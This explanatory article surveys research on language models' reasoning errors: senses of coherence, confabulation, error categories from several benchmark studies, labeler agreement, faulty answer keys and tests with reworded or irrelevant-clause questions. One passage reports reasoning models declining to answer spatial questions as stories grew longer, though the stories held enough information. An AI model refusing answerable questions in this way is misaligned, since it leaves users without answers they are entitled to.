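# Whether the reasoning errors of language models are semantically coherent or arbitrary

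## What would make a reasoning error coherent, and what would make it arbitrary?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out several lines of working before they answer a question, and some of their answers are wrong. A model may misread a question as a hurried student might, then reason correctly from there. It may also give a number with no apparent connection to the question or to its own working. Researchers want to know how many of these errors are coherent and how many are arbitrary, partly because the answer determines which methods can catch them. But "coherent" has at least four meanings in this literature, and an error can be coherent in one sense and arbitrary in another.

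### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes the loop that uses these probabilities to produce prose. The program starts with some text, picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. Because the loop never goes back to change a token, an error early in a reply remains in the text from which the model predicts everything that follows.

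The program can choose a token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws one at random but picks likelier tokens more often. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. Suppose that after "12 × 8 =" a model gives "96" a probability of 90 percent and "86" a probability of 6 percent. Greedy decoding writes 96 every time, while plain sampling writes 86 about once in 17 runs. Which run a user gets depends on the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

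A setting called temperature controls how much the randomness matters. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and so raises the odds of 96 over 86 from 15:1 to 225:1. How often a model seems to repeat itself therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. As T falls to 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same reply every time. In practice, replies still vary on the services through which developers query models, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

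A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, explains why these steps help. Researchers gave models prompts such as "find the mother of the singer of the hit song Superstition". The models readily found Stevie Wonder, but they could fail to find his mother when his name emerged too late in the network's layers for the remaining layers to use it. Splitting the problem into simpler requests gives the model another pass through its layers for each one. At first, people had to write prompts that split the problem. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains unprompted, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors of several such models.

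The same loop that generates the reasoning steps also generates the final answer, as the last few tokens. Nothing in the procedure forces the answer to agree with the steps.

### What counts as wrong

To mark an answer wrong, a researcher needs a target to compare it with. Hägele and colleagues use the correct option on multiple-choice exams and automatic tests that the code has to pass on programming tasks. For free text, Tan and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as a reference answer.

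These criteria are a little rough. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Most people would accept either "1998" or "1 October 1998", but an over-strict comparison treats them as different answers. Some failures contain no mistaken claim. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), which sorts the errors of compressed models on a general-knowledge exam, includes a reply that paraphrased the four options and then broke off before choosing one.

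Grading only the final answer also misses some faulty reasoning. If a model answers the problem discussed below by writing 12 × 8 = 86 and then 86 − 30 = 66, its two errors cancel and it gets full marks. For this reason, *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) applies its list of reasoning faults to correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

### Four senses of "coherent"

A language model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens. There were 96 pens, so the correct answer is 66. Four possible wrong replies are "30" with no working, "56" after miscalculating 12 × 8 as 86, "96" as the final answer after a chain of thought that correctly reaches 66, and "417" with no working.

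An **input-respecting** error keeps the facts of the question or correctly answers an identifiable misreading of it. "30" qualifies because it would be correct if the question were how many pens the shop sold. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) includes a category for such errors in its classification of mathematical mistakes, and gives the example of a model that computes an area when asked for a perimeter.

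A **step-consistent** error follows validly from the model's own earlier steps, at least one of which is false. The reply "56" is step-consistent because 86 − 30 is 56, and correcting the one wrong product gives the right answer. The reply that reaches 66 but gives 96 as its answer is not step-consistent, because its last line contradicts the working. A contradiction can also occur between adjacent statements. While ranking growth rates, one of the compressed models in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* called the exponent 1/2 the smallest and then immediately called it the fastest.

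A **repeatable** error is a wrong answer that the same model gives again when asked the same question again. A single reply can't show whether an error is repeatable. Even an answer that looks like noise, such as "417", would be highly repeatable if the model gave it in nineteen out of twenty samples.

A **patterned** error is one that a theory, another model or knowledge of the mechanism would have predicted. An example is the answer 86 for 12 × 8. Someone multiplying on paper computes 8 × 2 = 16, writes the 6 and carries the 1, then computes 8 × 1 = 8 and adds the carried 1 to get 9, for a product of 96. Forgetting the carry gives 86. A theory that models drop carries would therefore predict 86, whether or not models actually multiply this way.

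| Wrong reply | Does it respect the input? | Does it follow from the steps? | What might have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | Yes: the number of pens sold | No steps to check | A habit of copying the last number in the question |
| "56", from 12 × 8 = 86 | Yes: it uses 12, 8 and 30 as given | Yes | A dropped carry |
| Steps reach 66, then "final answer 96" | Yes, on the answer alone: the stock before the sale | No | A habit of copying an intermediate result |
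| "417" | No | No steps to check | Nothing obvious |

The table also shows how easily a generous reader can find sense in an error. The answer "30" may come from misreading the question or from a crude habit of copying the last number given, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. An ingenious reader can invent a misreading to explain nearly any number. A claim that errors are input-respecting or patterned is therefore much more convincing when the researcher listed the acceptable misreadings, or made the prediction, before looking at the replies.

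### How the senses come apart

Suppose we turn the pens problem into a multiple-choice question where option B is 417. A model that tends to choose B regardless of its content will repeatedly answer 417. Someone who knows about this tendency will see a pattern in the error, but the error has nothing to do with pens. The model's apparent belief in 417 disappears when the options are shuffled.

This case underlies a real dispute over the word "coherent". Hägele and colleagues measure "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a broken model that gives one fixed answer to every question would count as extremely coherent on this measure. The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't invalidate the measurement. A researcher on the paper replied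 to the critique, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposing the narrower "cross-sample error-consistency", which is close to what "repeatable" means here.

Conversely, errors can reflect the meaning of the input without repeating. Suppose we ask a model the pens question three times and it answers "30" (the pens sold), "96" (the pens before the sale) and "126" (reading "sells" as "buys"). Each answer would be correct for a similar question, but all three are different.

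An error can also follow from the model's earlier steps but not from the question. For example, a model might start with 447 pens, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, and correctly subtract 30 to get 417. An error can also have a pattern without occurring every time. If a model drops a carry in 6 percent of its samples, a theory can predict what the mistake will look like without predicting which samples will contain it.

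### Confabulation

"Hallucination" is now a popular word for almost any kind of error a language model makes. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for one kind: a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception from its training data, false statements that earn the model a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A blog post by OATML (2024), their research group at Oxford, describes confabulation as the model making something up "for 'no reason'", which can be tested by asking again with a different seed.

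In the vocabulary above, a confabulation is a wrong answer that is not repeatable. An answer can be arbitrary in this way and still be meaningful. G12D, for example, is one letter away from the right answer and is a variant of the same protein that the drug targets. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, several times what the protein STARD10 does, it gave it a role in a growth pathway, in the cell's internal skeleton and in the recombination of genes. These answers are incompatible, but each describes something a protein might do.

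Other writers use the word more loosely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* includes a cause in its definition, which is that the model answers without enough knowledge to support what it says. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, apply the word to the plausible but absurd explanations that models can give for their own errors, and don't mention asking the same question twice. The definition by seed is more practical because anyone can check it by resampling, whereas a lack of knowledge is hard to observe from outside.

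### Two expectations, and what they predict

Some people suspect that language models' reasoning errors are close to random, while others suspect that they have structure. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that the errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster by topic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports the view that they have structure, with the finding that particular mistakes in everyday reasoning recur across the language models it tested.

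The structured view also has numbers behind it, though they need some care. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage applications, contrasts random guessing with what it calls "consistent false belief". Its designers made two sets of documents for each question and computed a risk ratio:

RR = Pr(second wrong | first wrong) / Pr(second wrong | first right)

A risk ratio of 1 would mean that an error on one version of a question doesn't help predict an error on the other. The ratios ran from 3.0 for a Mistral model through 6.8 for GPT-5.5 to 10.7 for Gemini in its baseline setup, and the study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs. The ratio alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because it can be high simply because some questions are harder than others. A model with no fixed beliefs that failed half of the questions 80 percent of the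 time and the other half 5 percent of the time, with an independent draw on each attempt, would have a risk ratio of about 4.2. The ratio also counts any pair of wrong answers, even if the mistakes differ, so it can show that a model tends to fail on a question without showing that it repeats the same mistake. The highest ratios are still difficult to explain by pure guessing.

Both hunches may be true of the same language model. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, told Communications of the ACM that current research points to rough internal models of the world working alongside shallower statistical shortcuts. A wrong internal model would tend to produce structured errors, while errors from a shortcut might look like noise until someone identified the shortcut.

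The two views have different implications for detecting errors. If errors are nearly random, it helps to ask a question repeatedly and combine the answers, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. Suppose a model answers the pens question ten times and gives 66 four times, with the other six answers scattered over 30, 56, 78, 96, 126 and 417. The most common answer is right, and the scatter is a sign that any single reply may be wrong. Taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. This method fails if the model answers 56 nine times and 66 once, because it selects the wrong answer and the strong agreement makes that answer look reliable. Tan and colleagues criticize the assumption that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. Farquhar, whose own detector (semantic entropy) relies on disagreement in meaning between samples, conceded in a University of Oxford press release (2024)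 that it will not catch a model's consistent mistakes.

Structure in errors is still useful because it makes them easier to correct. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, notes that systematic errors share a cause, so one fix removes many of them, while random errors have no single cause and limit how well a system can perform in practice. Someone who knows that a model drops carries, for example, can recheck only its multiplications. The guide puts hallucinations in a separate category because the model generates them independently of the source text. In the terms used here, they fail to respect the input.

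That failure is often the easiest kind for a person to notice. A reader who remembers that the shop had fewer than a hundred pens will immediately reject 417. The same reader will miss the error in 56, because the working is tidy and the subtraction is correct, and would have to redo the multiplication to find it.

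## What kinds of mistakes do language models make when they reason?

Researchers who study faulty reasoning usually sort a model's wrong answers into categories. The categories vary between studies, but six come up often. The first five examples in the table below are answers by LaMDA, a Google model, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The sixth is a fault that *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports from models that had to translate short stories into a programming language.

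| Kind of mistake | Task | What the model wrote | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 3 rose bushes have 25 roses each, and each rose has 8 thorns. How many thorns? | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 | 600 |
| Misread question | Of 110 coins, there are 30 more gold than silver. How many are gold? | 110 − 30 = 80 silver, so 30 gold | 70 |
| Missing step | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. How many in both? | The second has 40, so 40 | 60 |
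| Invalid inference | Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines? | He is fictional, so he can do anything, so yes | No |
| Invented fact | Today's date in 2020 reads the same backwards. What is the date tomorrow? | Today is 02/29/2020, so 03/01/2020 | 02/03/2020 |
| Malformed output | Write "A is to the left of B" as a line of code | left(A, B) without the closing full stop, so the program won't run | left(A, B). |

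The six labels fit loosely. LaMDA invented today's date in the palindrome question, but we could equally say that it failed to work out which date reads the same backwards. Some mistakes fit none of the labels. When asked what you wait alongside in a reception area, LaMDA wrote that only people fit the description and then chose option (e), hotels.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey the research on a larger scale and sort it by kind of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be intuitive judgment, formal logic and mathematics, or reasoning about the physical world. The failure can be fundamental to how the models work, limited to one domain, or a matter of robustness, meaning that performance looks adequate until someone slightly rewords the question. This scheme helps readers find studies of a topic such as moral judgment, but it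 is less useful for understanding a single wrong answer, because an arithmetic slip and a misread question on the same maths test could fall into the same category.

None of these categories matches any of the four senses of coherence, but a single example often shows whether an error is consistent with the input or follows from the model's own steps. For instance, the palindrome answer is step-consistent because March 1 follows February 29.

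### LaMDA's mistakes in 2022

Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples in a prompt would lead a model to write out its steps and get more answers right. They took a random sample of 50 wrong answers from the largest version of LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They sorted the answers by the edit that would make the written steps correct.

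Four of the 50 (8 percent) were right apart from the arithmetic, like the answer about thorns. Eight (16 percent) had a wrong number in an otherwise sound chain. In one of these, a woman coaches 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at 30 dollars an hour, and LaMDA computed her hours as 15 × 30 instead of 15 × 50. Eleven (22 percent) were missing one step. The other 27 (54 percent) needed substantial rewriting, almost always because LaMDA had misunderstood something in the question.

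These shares make arithmetic errors look rarer than they were. A further 34 percent of the answers contained a calculation error alongside some other fault, and Wei and colleagues counted those under the other fault. One of them, the answer about the coach, ends by adding 20 × 1,750 and 30 × 450 to get 36,500, when the sum is 48,500.

Wei and colleagues also used the word "incoherent", applying it to eight of the 27 worst answers, in which some statement did not follow from earlier ones or violated basic knowledge of the world. One of these answers, about the share of a dance class that took hip-hop, subtracts 25 + 20 from 25 + 20 and gets 100 percent. A statement that does not follow from earlier ones is close to a failure of step-consistency. Although the model solved only 14.3 percent of the problems, they judged a minority of its wrong answers to be incoherent.

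Fifty answers is a small sample, and Wei and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how far off the percentages could be. If a calculator would have fixed 8 percent of LaMDA's wrong answers, adding one should have raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points, but accuracy rose by only three or four when they tried it.

They also read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a newer Google model. Twenty were failures of understanding, 18 lacked a step, and seven had other errors, such as repetitive text. The 540-billion-parameter version got many of the same problems right, across all three groups. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the feet to 48 inches and answered 8.

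### Misunderstandings in 2024

By 2024, several leading models answered more than 94 percent of GSM8K problems correctly, which left few errors to study. *Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by chaining its problems together with conditions. One chained problem describes Janet's egg sales, then states that if she makes 16 dollars a day, James runs three sprints, and otherwise he runs two. She makes 18 dollars, so the solver has to conclude that James runs two sprints before working out how far he runs. In the "backward" version, the condition depends on a problem that appears later in the text.

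GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 97 percent of single problems right. With ten problems in a chain, it got 50 percent right in the forward version and 5.5 percent in the backward version. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did much better on these chains, with 81.5 percent right in the forward version and 92.5 percent in the backward version.

Miner and colleagues read 40 wrong answers each from GPT-4o and o1-preview and found no calculation errors. Misunderstandings were the largest group, and for GPT-4o they were the only kind that stood out. The errors of o1-preview were more varied and included what Miner and colleagues call "wrong path" errors, where a model solves one problem correctly and then takes the wrong branch, skips a step, or adds a branch that isn't in the question.

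The 2022 and 2024 studies both include a problem in which Stephen's groceries come to 40 dollars and the delivery company adds a 25 percent fee, a 3-dollar charge and a 4-dollar tip. In the 2022 study, the smaller version of PaLM left out the tip and answered 53 dollars instead of 57. In the 2024 study, a model treated the 40 dollars as already including the fee and divided by 1.25 to recover the original bill. That error is input-respecting, since the division would be correct for a bill that included the fee. Another common misunderstanding was treating a condition such as "if it is true there are 17 ripe oranges" as a fact and working backward to make the rest of the problem fit.

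The evidence that models now misunderstand questions instead of making arithmetic slips is weaker than it looks. The chained problems contain conditions that the original ones lack, so there is more to misunderstand. The samples are also small. If one in twenty of GPT-4o's errors were a calculation error, a random sample of 40 errors would still include none of them about one time in eight. Outside the sample, GPT-4o did get a calculation wrong on some questions and repeated it until it hit the output limit, after around 100,000 characters.

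Miner and colleagues suggest that their two models may also differ because one kind of error can hide another. A model that misunderstands a question at the start may never reach the step where it would have taken the wrong branch. If they are right, the mix of errors can change a great deal when a model improves at one thing, even if its other abilities stay the same.

### Mistakes in formal languages

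Two more recent studies had models write in a formal language, so that a program could check the result.

McPheat and colleagues gave language models stories made of sentences such as "A is to the left of B", then asked where one thing was relative to another. The model only had to translate the story and question into a logic program, which a separate piece of software, called a solver, used to work out the answer. The solver got every question right when given perfect translations, so the researchers could attribute any failure to the model's translation. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, fell from about 90 percent when the answer depended on one sentence to about 30 percent when it depended on a hundred.

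An error here is syntactic if the program did not run, and semantic if it ran but gave a wrong answer, no answer or several answers. Larger models' errors tended to be semantic, while smaller models' were more often syntactic. Most of the syntactic errors were minor, like the missing full stop in the table.

McPheat and colleagues also had models answer the questions directly, without a solver. This revealed a different kind of failure in reasoning models, which began to decline to answer as the stories got longer. The researchers marked this as wrong because the stories always contain enough information to answer.

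In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) tested ten models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3, on three skills from a first course in logic. One was translating sentences into logical notation. "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx), or "for every x, if x is a rath, then x is uffish". Half of the sentences used nonsense words from Lewis Carroll so that knowledge of the world would not help. The models got 1,803 of 6,000 translations wrong. Of the wrong translations, 50.2 percent were well-formed formulas that meant something different from the sentence. The rest had structural faults, such as misplaced parentheses or a predicate with the wrong number of arguments.

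Another task was to build a countermodel, which is a small imaginary world where an argument's premises are all true and its conclusion is false. An example argument is "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath". A world with two creatures refutes it if one is an uffish rath and the other is Zindle, who is uffish but not a rath. Of the models' 2,020 wrong countermodels, 72.9 percent described a well-defined world that failed to refute the argument, usually because a premise was false in it. The others left out a definition or garbled one.

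In the last task, the models had to choose which of six conclusions followed from a set of premises. In 58.4 percent of the 980 wrong responses, the model chose the correct answer but also at least one conclusion that did not follow. Rabern and colleagues think this suggests that the models have difficulty ruling out plausible alternatives. However, a model that ticked all six options would produce the same pattern.

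These totals mostly reflect the weaker models' errors. Llama 3.1 8B made about 516 of the 1,803 translation errors, while o3 made about 28 of them and about four of the 2,020 failed countermodels. We can't tell from the pooled percentages what kinds of errors o3 made, let alone what kinds later, stronger models make.

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested a newer group of seven models, including GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on a different kind of reasoning. Each model was given facts and observations and had to propose the simplest rules that would explain the observations. Common errors included reversing a rule (proposing that all mammals are cats instead of that all cats are mammals) and bringing in things that were not in the question. These things were irrelevant, but they could usually be traced to worked examples earlier in the prompt. Models also sometimes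 repeated an observation as its own explanation, which Sun and Saparov count as a valid but low-quality answer.

### A "semantic error" need not be a coherent one

These studies use the word "semantic" in two ways, neither of which implies that the error makes sense. Wei and colleagues, like Miner and colleagues, call an error semantic when the model fails to understand the question. McPheat and colleagues and Rabern and colleagues use the word as programmers do, for output that has the right form but the wrong meaning.

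Suppose a model translates "All raths are uffish" as "Everything uffish is a rath". This is a recognizable mistake that a student might make. If the model instead wrote "Nothing is a rath", it would be much harder to see how the error arose. The checking program would give both translations the same label, because both are proper formulas with the wrong meaning. Similarly, McPheat and colleagues classify an error as semantic both when a model writes that B is to the left of A although the story says A is to the left of B, and when it makes up a fact that the story never mentions. In their data, made-up facts, whether extra or wrong, were a major reason why programs produced several answers at once.

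A shift from syntactic to semantic errors in larger models therefore shows that they follow the rules of the notation better, but not whether their remaining errors come from misreading the input. To find that out, someone would have to compare each wrong formula with the original sentence and identify what misreading, if any, would produce it.

Malformed output can also make a model's understanding look worse than it is. A translation that lacks only a full stop, for example, may reflect a perfect understanding of the story. When Rabern and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training on translation and countermodels, its accuracy at picking valid conclusions fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent, mostly because more responses never chose an option. The share that chose one fell from 97.3 to 61.0 percent, while accuracy among those responses barely changed, from 37.7 to 35.0 percent.

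### How reliable are the labels?

In the two earlier studies, researchers read the answers and assigned the labels themselves. Neither error analysis reports how often a second reader would have chosen the same label, and some of the choices are debatable. Wei and colleagues also read 50 correct answers. In one, about a man with two houses, LaMDA's answer first gives 12 windows for each house and then 20 for both together. The first figure is wrong, since each house has ten. Because the final answer of 20 was right, they recorded this as sound reasoning with "underspecified statements". If the final answer had been wrong, a reader might well have labeled the same sentences a misunderstanding.

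*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents perform on reasoning tasks, comes with a direct test of agreement. Two people separately went through records of agents' work and decided, for each of 17 kinds of error, whether it was present. They agreed on 86.8 percent of the decisions. That sounds high, but most kinds of error are absent from most records, so two people who mostly answered "no" would agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

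κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.472, which implies a chance agreement of about 75 percent. This means the two people achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. That level of agreement shows that the categories are meaningful, but a difference of a few percentage points between two kinds of error is not very reliable.

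Labeling with a language model is cheaper than having people do it, and in this test the model's labels agreed with two people's labels about as well as theirs agreed with each other. The model's average agreement was 88.0 percent, with a kappa of 0.538, but it was 91.5 percent with one person and 84.5 percent with the other. A lab that used the model would in effect adopt something close to the first person's judgment, and the agreement figures don't show that this person was right.

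Using a program to check answers avoids such disagreements. Rabern and colleagues used the solver Z3 to determine whether two formulas were equivalent, but GPT-4o first had to extract each answer from the surrounding text. To test this step, they had GPT-4o review 100 of the extractions, and it flagged five as doubtful. A person then checked those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. Their estimate of 98 to 99 percent accuracy therefore relies on GPT-4o's review for the 85 extractions that nobody checked by hand. Even so, a small error rate in extraction would not change the large percentages above much.

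### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the answers counted as errors in these collections are correct. In the sample that Miner and colleagues read, three in 80 answers were correct, but the grading program had marked them wrong. In some of these, the model had shown that a condition was false without stating the number that the program checked for.

Other apparent mistakes come from flawed questions or answer keys. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three of the authors reviewed 127 questions that a model had apparently got wrong. By majority vote, they judged that 20 of these (15.7 percent) were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The individual reviewers' figures ranged from 13.4 to 20.5 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample included extra questions that a language model had flagged as suspect.

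The reviewers blamed the question 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The study concludes that people are more willing than the models to blame the question. The gap for GPT-5.4 is probably smaller than reported. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of reviewers on 112 of the 127 questions, but the majority blamed the model on only 107. GPT-5.4 must therefore have blamed the question at least five times (3.9 percent), so the 2.6 percent figure can't describe the same sample.

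Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the faulty questions stay in the test. If a key is wrong on 3 percent of questions, a model that actually fails 30 percent of the time will have a few spurious errors among many real ones. If a model actually fails 2 percent of the time, more than half of its apparent errors could be spurious.

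## Does a wrong answer still respect what the question says?

A single wrong answer rarely shows whether a model followed what the question says, so researchers usually change the question and check how the answer changes. In the problem about the shop's pens, a researcher can write "a dozen boxes" instead of "12 boxes", and the answer should stay at 66. Changing "sells" to "buys" barely alters the wording, but the answer should rise to 126. Adding that five of the pens are blue should make no difference, and a model that now answers 61 has subtracted the blue pens. Researchers can also keep the original question and look for a different one to which the wrong answer would be correct.

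### Changing the wording and changing the meaning

Rewording alone now has little effect on accuracy. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on paraphrases of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +1.0 percentage points, and hardly changed for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. An average like this can hide changes that cancel out, since paraphrasing might turn 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so testing whether rewording changes individual answers requires repeated samples of the original for comparison.

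Singh and colleagues also made larger changes, moving the same numbers and calculation into a new story, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumor. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.8 points. Part of that drop comes from how they chose the questions, because they tried each new version on three other models and discarded many of those that all three got right, which left a harder set. Because the correct answer never changes, a model that recognized the old problem and recalled its answer would also get full marks without having read the new story.

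*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by changing the numbers, and so the answers. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. New names affected the models less than new numbers did. GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.0 percent on the original questions and 94.9 percent on the new versions, while a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models match questions to patterns in their training data. They acknowledge that these drops are not significant under a statistical test that critics prefer. Accuracy figures also can't show whether a model's wrong answer to a new version was the correct answer to the original question, which would be much better evidence of recall.

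The opposite test changes the meaning and keeps most of the words. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" implies that something hit the post, while "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" leaves the matter open. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave models many sentences like these and asked whether a conclusion, such as "something hit the post", was true, false or neither. The 2023 version of ChatGPT treated both kinds of phrase as a reason to say "true". When it wrote out its reasoning first, it treated both as a reason not to. Either way, it reacted to the extra phrase but not to what the phrase meant. People found the questions trivial, and the majority vote of three annotators was right 97.55 percent of the time.

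Two versions of GPT-4 in that study show why a test needs both kinds of item. The later version did better where the conclusion followed from the text, but worse where it did not. On sentences with words such as "allegedly", which leave the conclusion open, the earlier version got 70 percent right and the later one no more than 38 percent. Answering "true" more often would produce both changes, even if the model understood the text as well as before.

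### Irrelevant facts

In a second, better-known experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. They called these clauses "NoOp", for "no operation". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent, and the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7 to 18.0 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, but its accuracy still fell from 92.7 to 77.4 percent.

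The wrong answers that they print are easy to interpret, because each one correctly answers a neighboring question.

| Question | Added fact | Model's answer | Correct answer | Question that the model's answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many kiwis does Oliver have? | Five were a bit smaller than average | 185 | 190 | How many has he, leaving out the small ones? |
| How much should Liam pay now? | Prices were 10 percent lower last year | $261.90 | $291 | What would he have paid last year? |
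| How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins? | The buyer plans to donate some of each | $39 | $60 | How much more did the loaves they keep cost? |

All three errors respect the input in the sense used here. The numbers come from the question, the arithmetic is right, and we can say exactly how the model misread the question. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

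Some of the added clauses may also be relevant. In the bakery question, the solver must find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of them. The word "if" suggests that the donation matters, which makes this error easier to excuse than the kiwi error. Schoolchildren learn that the numbers in a word problem are usually there for a reason, and some would probably subtract too.

The NoOp questions might also be harder simply because they are longer and contain more numbers. To control for this, Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote a matching set of questions whose added clauses have the same length and numbers but are neutral descriptions. They re-created the NoOp questions themselves because Mirzadeh's group had not released them. In Llama-3.3-70B, they traced the failure to the stage where the model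 selects operations, before it fills in the numbers. This fits the kiwi answer, which has the right quantities but an extra subtraction.

Newer models still make these mistakes, although the evidence on the strongest ones is thin. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 used irrelevant details of Bangla school problems in their reasoning. *DAGGER* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when such details are added to Bangla problems. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without special training in reasoning, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set of problems. Reasoning models lost less, between 14.2 and 19.9 points. The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question, such as a friend's pens in a problem about yours. These models are mostly small and were working in a language with relatively little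 training data, so a leading model's losses in English could be much smaller. The closest evidence on such a model is from Singh and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 lost 3.8 points on GSM-Plus, a collection that mixes irrelevant facts with several other changes.

### Sentences nested inside sentences

An irrelevant clause can lead a model to use too much of the text. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests for the opposite failure, where a model relies on what usually happens instead of the text. It uses sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". The nouns and verbs pair up from the inside out: the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. Each extra clause adds a noun and a verb, and the longest sentences have seven nouns, with six clauses nested in the main one.

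Half of the 360 sentences describe plausible events. GPT-4 wrote these, and the researchers corrected them. For the other half, a program gave each noun an action typical of the next noun in the sentence. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", for example, the waiter and the mailman do each other's jobs. Each half has 30 sentences at each depth. The two halves share their grammatical structures but not their words, so they differ in more than plausibility.

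The test has six questions about each noun, or 9,720 questions in all. The easy ones ask who did what to whom. The medium ones ask how many entities the sentence mentions or, for example, what the entity that was chased did. The hard ones ask what led to an action or what followed from it. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, along with a reasoning version of each. The table averages their published results for the three models without reasoning.

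| Nested clauses | Easy questions, plausible sentences | Easy questions, implausible sentences | Plausible advantage over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% | 1 point |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 7 points |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 10 points |
| 4 | 72% | 41% | 12 points |
| 5 | 67% | 37% | 12 points |
| 6 | 60% | 32% | 11 points |

With one nested clause, the models answer questions about implausible sentences almost as well as questions about plausible ones. In these averages, the advantage of plausible sentences grows up to four clauses and then levels off, although Madhusudan and colleagues write that it grows with every level. Their headline figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, is also hard to reconcile with their other results. Claude's gap is that large on easy questions about the deeper sentences, but over all questions it stays below 13 points at every depth.

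The effect of plausibility depends heavily on the question. For "What did X do?", accuracy was 78.8 percent on plausible sentences and 51.2 percent on implausible ones. For questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?", the difference was only 1.8 points. On questions about the consequences of an entity's involvement, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4 percent against 14.8). The researchers think familiar associations mislead the models on these questions. But the scores are so low that the models may simply have failed to interpret the questions correctly.

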